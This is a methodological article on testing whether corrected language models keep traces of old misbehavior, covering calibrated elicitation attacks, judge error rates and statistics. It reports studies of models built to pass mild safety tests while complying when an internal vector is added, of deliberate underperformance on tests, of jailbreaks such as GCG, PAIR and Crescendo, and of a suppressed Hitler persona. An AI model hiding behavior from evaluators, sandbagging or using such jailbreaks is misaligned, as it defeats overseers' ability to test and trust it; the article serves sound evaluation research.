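In the last experiment, Kane, Jiao and colleagues compared three behaviors in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The search behind *WeirdChat* had found prompts that made this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, after more than 900,000 attempts at each. The researchers trained the model on each behavior separately and divided the score at each share by the score after training with all the parameters. At 5%, this ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.78, and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. Lashing out first appeared at a share of 10% and recommending drugs at 15%.

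This agrees with the prompt search, but it has another possible explanation. Any model might learn to make false claims about code more easily than to abuse its users, because ordinary safety training does less to prevent such claims. Different models also wrote the examples for the different behaviors. Running the same three trainings on a model that doesn't make false claims about running code would help settle this.

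Kane, Jiao and colleagues did not establish how often their method gives false alarms or misses a behavior. The method also needs examples of the behavior, and it doesn't reveal which inputs would trigger the behavior. Needing examples is a serious limit for an auditor looking for unknown flaws, but much less so for a developer who has just corrected a known flaw and probably still has the flawed training data.

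Related work suggests that the contrast between corrected and never-trained models will be sharp for some behaviors and absent for others. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compared models that had lost a skill with models that never had it. In chess, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as much training text to acquire the skill as the other models needed to regain it. For subject-verb agreement in models of ordinary web text, the never-taught models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as much, so they sometimes needed less.

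### A model that passes the simple tests

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models to pass weak tests and fail stronger ones. They started from three small open models that refuse harmful requests, and trained a "dissociated" version of each. Each dissociated model refuses just as the original does in ordinary use, but complies if someone adds a small fixed vector to its internal state at one middle layer.

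The altered models complied with plain harmful requests as rarely as the originals or slightly less often, so these requests did not expose them. Ready-made jailbreaks did not separate the models consistently either, since they worked better on the altered Llama than on its original but worse on the altered Gemma. A classifier trained on the originals' internal activity also failed to distinguish the altered models from the originals.

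| Test | Gemma 2 2B: original, altered | Llama 3.2 3B: original, altered | Qwen 2.5 3B: original, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests: compliance | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Optimized change to the internal state: compliance | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Harmful fine-tuning: average steps to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

The second test searched for a small change to the internal state that would make the model comply, without using the vector from training. Random changes of the same size produced compliance on at most 12% of requests, so the altered models were not just fragile to any change of that size. In the third test, the researchers first checked at step 5, so the altered models may have started complying even sooner.

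Both of those tests require access to the model's weights, but on Llama an attack through the input also separated the two versions. Jiang and colleagues ran GCG, a gradient-based search for text to add to a request, for up to 500 steps on each of 25 harmful requests. The altered model complied with 13 and the original with 4. The search aims for a compliant opening to the reply, and it reached one on all 25 requests with the altered model and on 22 with the original. The attack seems too strong to separate the models by that count alone, but they differed in how many steps the search needed. The median successful search took 21 steps with the altered model and 166 with the original.

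The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary corrections produce one. Jiang and colleagues ran similar tests on four released models with standard safety training and found no large weakness of this kind in any of them. The experiment still gives testers a reason not to treat several failed attacks as independent evidence when all the attacks are mild.

### Calibrating on models of known status

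A tester can find the most informative attack strength by tuning the attack on models already known to have or lack the old behavior, and only then using it on the corrected model. The tester can't choose the strength from the corrected model alone, because nobody yet knows whether any of the old behavior is left in it.

To choose an attack strength, the tester needs at least one model without the behavior, such as a never-trained model, and one with a faint remnant of it. The developer can make the second by applying a shortened version of the correction to a copy of the uncorrected model, then confirming that the copy still occasionally shows the behavior when asked plain questions. The uncorrected model itself is usually too easy a target. Suppose it had a 10% chance of showing the behavior per attempt and the never-trained model had a 0.1% chance. The gap between their chances of showing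 it at least once would be widest at about 45 attempts. With that budget, a model with a 1% chance per attempt would differ from the never-trained model by only 32 percentage points, compared with 70 at the larger budget that suits it best, and a model with a 0.2% chance would differ by about 4.

Here is an invented calibration for the capitals habit, using prefills of increasing length.

| Capitalized text at the start of the reply | Never-trained model | Model with a known faint remnant | Gap in points |
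|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 1 |
| One word | 4% | 35% | 31 |
| A few words | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| A full paragraph | 97% | 99% | 2 |

The one-word prefill separates the models best. The procedure from there is as follows.

1. Measure the chosen strength again on new questions, as with any prompt that a search has picked.
2. Run it on a second never-trained model, trained separately, to see how large a gap appears between two models that both lack the habit.
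3. Fix the prompts, the budget, the sampling settings, the judge and the rule for deciding what counts as a remnant.
4. Test the corrected model on questions that played no part in the calibration, and run all the control models again on those same questions.

If the corrected model then scores 20%, while a correction-only model scores about 4% like the never-trained one, some of the habit has probably survived, though less than in the calibration model. If the corrected model scores 4%, any remnant is either weaker than the test was built to find or triggered by something other than a capitalized opening. If no strength separates the known models, the tester should stop, because the attack can't show whether the habit survived.

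Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, applied this idea to methods for removing facts from two very small language models. One set of reference models had never learned the facts, which were the birthplaces of invented people. Another set had learned them and then undergone unlearning that could change only the upper layers, so the facts were certain to remain in the lower ones. Plain questions barely separated the two sets, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Tests of the models' internal activity, and of how fast they relearned the facts, scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

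Those tests had passed calibration, but they disagreed when Kaleem used them on models treated with standard unlearning methods. Classifiers reading the models' internal activity found about as little trace of the facts as in a model that had never learned them, but the relearning test showed that the treated models relearned the facts much faster than such a model would. The reference models kept their facts in one particular form, and the standard methods apparently left a different kind of trace. Calibration models should therefore be made with the same kind of correction as the model under test, preferably with several variants of it.

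Kaleem also found a signal that needs only the model's output probabilities. Every unlearned model gave the forgotten answer a far lower probability than a never-taught model did. The gap shows that training pushed the answer down, but not whether the model still has the knowledge. A normalized recovery below zero is ambiguous in the same way.

A calibration can also fail because the practice models are too easy. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, a team had to find which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team fine-tuned each model on a single correct answer, expecting this to raise an honest model's score less than longer training would. They checked this on practice-round models whose status they already knew and on a reference model they knew to be honest.

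In the real round, the method exposed one underperforming model that the team had missed using transcripts and prompts. But it also raised an honest model's score on one test by 10 points, and the team wrongly continued to suspect that model. They classified only two of the five models correctly. The practice models had been simple, but the makers of the final five had given the honest ones odd habits to attract suspicion.

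A large gain is also a poor measure of how much hidden ability a model had before the attack. After the game, the researchers found that the same training would have raised the other underperforming model's score by about 35 points on the test where it held back, while the password that unlocked its hidden ability raised it by only 13.

### Diagnosing a remnant and estimating risk

One objection is that real attackers have no reason to stop at the most informative strength and will use the longest prefill and the largest budget available to bring the old behavior back. If a test avoids strong attacks because they also work on never-trained models, it could reassure a developer whose product is still vulnerable.

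The objection is correct about risk, but calibration is for diagnosis, which means finding out whether the correction left some of the old behavior behind. Diagnosis depends on the difference between the corrected and never-trained models, while risk depends on how often a realistic attacker succeeds against the corrected model, whatever the reason. In the example with chances of 0.1% and 1%, an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts per question succeeds almost every time on either model. Removing the remnant would barely lower that attacker's success rate, so the developer would need some other protection, such as a limit on attempts or a filter on replies.

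The remnant would still matter to ordinary users. If the cue that brings out the capitals appears by chance in a million everyday conversations, the corrected model will produce them in about 10,000 of those conversations and the never-trained model in about 1,000. The developer can also use the diagnosis to decide whether to trust the same correction method with the next flaw.

Taylor and colleagues similarly distinguish detecting underperformance from removing it. Detection has to avoid both false alarms and misses. Removal only has to ensure that no model ends up underperforming, so it can use training that also raises honest models' scores. They recommend that developers use such training for now, even though it doesn't reliably show which models were holding back. Likewise, a tester estimating risk can use the strongest attack available, even if it also works on the never-trained model.

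A developer should therefore run two tests and report them separately. The first uses the frozen, calibrated attack and compares the corrected model with its controls. The second runs an adaptive search with a realistic attacker's budget and access, and reports the corrected model's raw rate of the old behavior. If the first test shows no gap and the second succeeds on 90% of questions, more training against the old habit is unlikely to help, because a model that never had the habit would probably also show the behavior under that attack. If the first shows a clear gap and the second rarely succeeds, the calibrated attack probably uses a cue that the search missed, and the tester should add that cue to the search and rerun the second test.

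## Judge errors, sample sizes and training seeds

A gap between a corrected model and its controls can come from judge errors, or from chance in the replies, the choice of questions or the training run. Testers have to allow for all of these before they conclude that a gap shows some of the old behavior remains, or that the absence of a gap shows the correction worked.

### How a judge distorts a rate

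Suppose a model shows the behavior in a true share α of its replies. The judge catches some of these (its true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags some of the clean replies (its false positive rate, FPR). With one attempt per item, Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate the tester should expect to measure:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge scores 80% of each system's replies correctly. Yet the average measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. Those figures imply the following error rates:

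| | TPR | FPR | Measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Second system | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The judge mostly errs by flagging clean replies from the first system and by missing real cases from the second. A tester who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would find no difference. Someone who knows the separate error rates can solve the formula for α:

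α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for both systems. When the behavior is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, a measured rate of 2.5% implies a true rate of about 0.6%. If the FPR is really 2.5%, the true rate is zero. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs many labelled replies, since two mistakes in 100 clean replies are compatible with an FPR from about 0.6% to 7%.

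Normalized recovery is less sensitive to judge errors because it divides one difference between measured rates by another. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on every model, each measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, and that factor cancels in the division. The factor cancels only under that condition and only for single-attempt rates.

A judge's error rate often differs between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges frequently misclassified one of Claude 2.1's ways of refusing as a harmful answer, a mistake they rarely made with other models. A correction can also change a model's style, so a judge's error rate may differ between the original and corrected models.

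Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, had this problem with a much simpler scorer while training models to ignore misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. At first, the scorer recorded the letter that the model rated most likely as the first token of its reply. But Llama often writes "(B)", and the scorer overlooked tokens that combine a bracket with a letter. It disagreed with the written answer on 6.9% of prompts for the original Llama and 19.7% for one corrected version. As a result, that correction seemed to make the model follow some kinds of hints more often. The researchers switched to scoring the written answers. Where they still needed the quick method, they required at least 97% agreement with the written answers.

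Testers therefore need to check the judge separately on the corrected model and on each control. People should label random samples of the replies the judge flagged and of those it passed, without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose the judge flags 40 of 1,000 replies. People confirm 30 of the 40 and find 2 real cases in a sample of 100 from the 960 it passed, which suggests that it missed about 19 in all. The estimated true rate is then 49 in 1,000, or 4.9%, compared with the judge's 4% and the 3% that testers would get by checking only the flagged replies.

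### Small errors over many attempts

False positives matter much more when one success in many attempts counts an item as recovered. The table shows how often a judge would flag at least one attempt from a model that never shows the behavior, if the judge's errors were independent.

| False positives per reply | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
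| 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |

If a judge wrongly flags 2% of the corrected model's replies and 0.5% of those from a control model that never had the flaw, the chance of at least one flag in 100 attempts would be about 47 points higher for the corrected model, even if neither model ever showed the behavior. If the error rates were swapped, the corrected model would look better than the control.

Scoring every apparent success again with a second judge reduces these false positives. If the second judge also has an FPR of 2% and makes its mistakes independently of the first, both will wrongly flag only 0.04% of clean replies. The second judge will also reject some real cases, but this matters little when an item has many attempts, because a question that often brings out the behavior will produce other successes.

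Two automated judges may make the same errors, and asking one judge twice may only repeat its mistake. People or a very different judge should therefore do the second scoring, using the same procedure for every model.

### Judges that give different verdicts

A model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, measured how much this affects success rates. They ran four jailbreaks against five open models and had two versions of Llama Guard, which classifies text as harmful or safe, judge the results up to ten times. They counted a jailbreak as consistent only if every verdict was "harmful".

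Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower with ten verdicts than with one, across 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. For the jailbreak PAIR, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The judge's temperature made a larger difference. At temperature 0, requiring ten verdicts instead of one changed nothing. Raising the temperature to 1.0 changed the rates by 15 to 54 points. The largest change was for Crescendo, a jailbreak that builds up over several turns, whose rate fell from 86% to 32% when all ten verdicts had to agree.

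Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that single verdicts overstate success doesn't quite follow, because ten harmful verdicts in a row is a very strict standard. A judge that recognizes a truly harmful reply 95% of the time will call it harmful in all ten independent checks only 60% of the time. The drop from one verdict to ten shows how inconsistent the judge is, but not how many of the replies were harmless. Requiring unanimous verdicts works well for finding clear successes, but comparing the judge with human labels is a better way to estimate a rate.

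Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness but none of the bias. For example, the larger Llama Guard gave lower success rates than the smaller one, and the gap grew with the size of the target model, reaching 20 points for the largest. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical output from a commercial model. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at that setting, the replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Testers should report the judge's exact version and temperature, and score a sample of replies twice to see how often the verdict changes.

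### Criteria for each question

Judges also disagree because their instructions are too general. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that existing evaluation systems lacked case-specific criteria. When they gave evaluators detailed guidelines for every question, the variance between evaluators fell by at least 76%. A bad guideline could still lead every evaluator to the same mistake, but other people can find the mistake by reading the guideline.

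Even a behavior as simple as writing in capitals needs such criteria. If a question asks for the abbreviations of five space agencies, a correct answer from any model could count as a recovery under Kwon and colleagues' 80% rule, because those abbreviations are written in capitals. The tester should either drop that question or write a separate rule for it.

Even if a judge identifies compliance perfectly, the measured rate can be misleading because answering the prompts sometimes wouldn't clearly violate the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as violating OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

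### Replies that the filter removes

Most tests of emergent misalignment exclude some replies before calculating a rate. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4o score each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. In their coding experiments, they first removed replies that were mostly code, then those with a coherence score of 50 or less, then those without a numerical alignment score, which included clear refusals. The misalignment rate was the share of the remaining replies that scored below 30 for alignment.

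These exclusions shrink the denominator, which can hide an improvement. Here is an invented example with 100 replies from each model.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent and misaligned | 20 | 10 |
| Coherent and aligned | 80 | 40 |
| Refusals, code or incoherent text | 0 | 50 |
| Misaligned share of the replies kept | 20% | 20% |
| Misaligned share of all replies | 20% | 10% |

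The correction had no effect on the rate of the old behavior among the replies kept, but it halved the rate among all replies. If the 50 excluded replies are sensible refusals, the second figure is a fairer measure of the correction, but if they are gibberish, that figure counts damage to the model as a success. Testers should report both rates and the number of replies removed for each reason.

Rates measured with different coherence thresholds aren't directly comparable. For one of their coding templates, Dubiński and colleagues raised the threshold from 50 to 99, so that only clearly coherent replies remained. An attack can also change how many replies the filter removes, as when a prompt asks for Python formatting and the filter excludes code. The tester should choose the filter before the test and use the same one for every model under a given attack.

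### What zero successes can rule out

Even with a perfect judge, a test that finds nothing leaves room for a rare behavior. If the true chance is p, then n independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest chance that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing, known as the upper 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

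| Attempts with no success | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 800 | 0.37% |
| 2,400 | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A model that gives no bad replies on the usual 800-reply test of emergent misalignment could still give them at a rate of 0.37%, or 3,700 in a million.

For small counts above zero, Monteuuis and colleagues use the Wilson interval. With a measured rate r, n replies and z = 1.96, its two ends are

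[r + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The more familiar formula, r ± z × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n), gives an interval of zero width when r is zero, as if finding no instances of the behavior in a test proved that it was gone.

### The evidence behind 0.41%

These limits apply to the result from Dubiński and colleagues, whose corrected GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under a coding template, while the untouched model gave none. They did not report a count. The rate amounts to about ten answers out of 2,400 if it covers all three training runs, or about three out of 800 if it covers only one. The larger count is more likely because they described the rate as ten times higher than on plain questions. That fits ten answers against one, whereas a count of three would imply an impossible third of an answer on plain questions.

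For ten misaligned answers in 2,400, the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 0.8%. If the untouched GPT-4o gave the standard 800 replies, its upper bound is 0.37%, so the two ranges overlap. If both models had the same true rate, the chance that all ten misaligned answers would come from corrected models would be 0.75^10, or 5.6%, because those models gave three quarters of the 3,200 replies. This is suggestive but not strong evidence of a difference. Sampling another 1,600 replies from the untouched model and again finding nothing would reduce the chance to 0.5^10, or 0.1%. When the behavior is rare, the control needs as many replies as the corrected model.

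The template's effect within the corrected models is better supported. If the template made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as ten answers to one in its favor would occur only 0.6% of the time.

Both calculations assume a perfect judge and independent replies. A false positive rate of 0.4% on the corrected models' replies could account for all ten answers, so someone should read them, which would take a few minutes. Stronger evidence that some misalignment remains is that Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models, and with other coding contexts, such as a note saying that the user is a Python programmer. It is reasonable to believe that some misalignment survived in GPT-4o, but the true rate could be half or twice the measured 0.41%.

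### Clustering by question and training run

Replies to the same question tend to resemble each other, so 800 replies to eight questions contain much less information than one reply to each of 800 questions. Two of the eight questions accounted for most of the misaligned answers in Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o run. A different set of eight might have given a misalignment rate of zero, or a rate several times higher.

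If none of eight randomly chosen questions brings out the behavior, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar questions that would do so is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. Collecting more replies to the same eight questions would not lower this bound.

Two models trained on the same data with the same settings can also differ because of the random seed, a number that determines chance details of training such as the order of the examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten inoculated models that differed only in the seed for their experiment with a hidden Hitler persona. When the models were given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate at which they called themselves Hitler ranged from 0% to 90%.

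The researchers asked each model for its name 1,000 times, so the rate for any single model was accurate to within about 3 points. A tester with only one of these models could have reported 0% or 90%, depending on the model, with a narrow interval either way. These figures exclude one of the ten runs, in which inoculation had failed to suppress the persona. Excluding it makes sense for studying what can bring a suppressed persona back, but a developer assessing the method's reliability should count it.

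The number of runs a tester needs depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know whether one model is safe to release can test that model alone. Showing that a correction method works requires several corrected models with different seeds, and several seeds for the never-trained controls too. If the behavior doesn't return in any of three runs, the upper bound on the share of runs in which it would return is still 63%.

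To calculate a confidence interval for a method, the tester should resample training runs as well as questions. With only three runs, though, resampling gives a poor estimate of how much runs can vary. A common alternative is the 95% interval from Student's t-distribution, which for three runs is their average plus or minus about 2.5 times their standard deviation. This interval is often very wide.

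### Thresholds set before the test

Gupta and colleagues show how to handle wide intervals honestly. Before each experiment, they wrote down what they expected and how they would score it, in a file that they only added to. Nobody outside the team certified the dates, and the team had seen some results before writing the later predictions. Of 27 scored outcomes, 14 matched the predictions, and the researchers listed the failures along with the successes.

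One prediction concerned relapse. After correcting their models, they trained them a little further on ordinary instructions and measured hint-following again. This tests for relapse after fine-tuning, not after an attack through the prompt, but the same statistics apply to both. The relapse fraction is the share of the improvement that was lost:

relapse fraction = (corrected model after fine-tuning − corrected model before) ÷ (uncorrected model − corrected model before)

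All four versions of consistency training were predicted to lose at least a quarter of their improvement on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The versions differ in what the training holds constant when a hint appears. The uncorrected Gemma followed misleading hints 49.0% of the time.

| What the training holds constant | Hint-following, before and after fine-tuning | Relapse fraction | 95% interval across test items | 95% interval across training runs |
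|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 11.6% → 18.5% | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.36 | −0.02 to 0.39 |
| Internal activity | 24.1% → 33.0% | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.73 | 0.25 to 0.46 |
| Attention patterns | 25.7% → 36.3% | 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.91 | 0.28 to 0.63 |
| Rate of each answer | 9.1% → 19.9% | 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.44 | 0.00 to 0.54 |

The prediction failed because the first fraction was below 0.25. But Gupta and colleagues also labelled each result as resolved if its interval across test items excluded the threshold, and unresolved if it didn't. All four results were unresolved. For the method that works on attention patterns, the data are compatible with losing anywhere from a twelfth of the improvement to nearly all of it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fraction was 0.62 for the method that works on internal activity and 0.54 for the one that works on attention patterns, and both were resolved as above 0.25.

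The choice of interval affects the labels. Across training runs, the intervals for internal activity and attention patterns lie just above 0.25, so those results would have counted as resolved. The three runs agreed well, but they all used the same limited set of test items. A tester should decide in advance whether the verdict has to cover variation across training runs or across test items, or use an interval that covers both.

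A relapse fraction above zero also does not show that the correction in particular wore off. The same fine-tuning raised hint-following in the uncorrected Gemma from 49.0% to 58.9%. After the researchers subtracted that rise, the four fractions fell to between −0.08 and 0.03, all within the variation between runs. A tester can therefore say that the corrected models followed hints more after fine-tuning, but not that their hint-following rose more than an uncorrected model's would.

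The same approach works for an elicitation attack. Before the test, the developer might allow a corrected model to exceed the never-trained model's rate by at most 5 points. If the whole interval for the difference lies below 5, the correction passes, and if it all lies above 5, the correction fails. If the interval includes 5, the tester needs to collect more data or report the result as inconclusive.

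The threshold also determines how many questions the test needs. When both rates are near 10%, measuring their difference to within 5 points takes about 280 questions per model, each asked once, and measuring it to within 2 points takes about 1,700.
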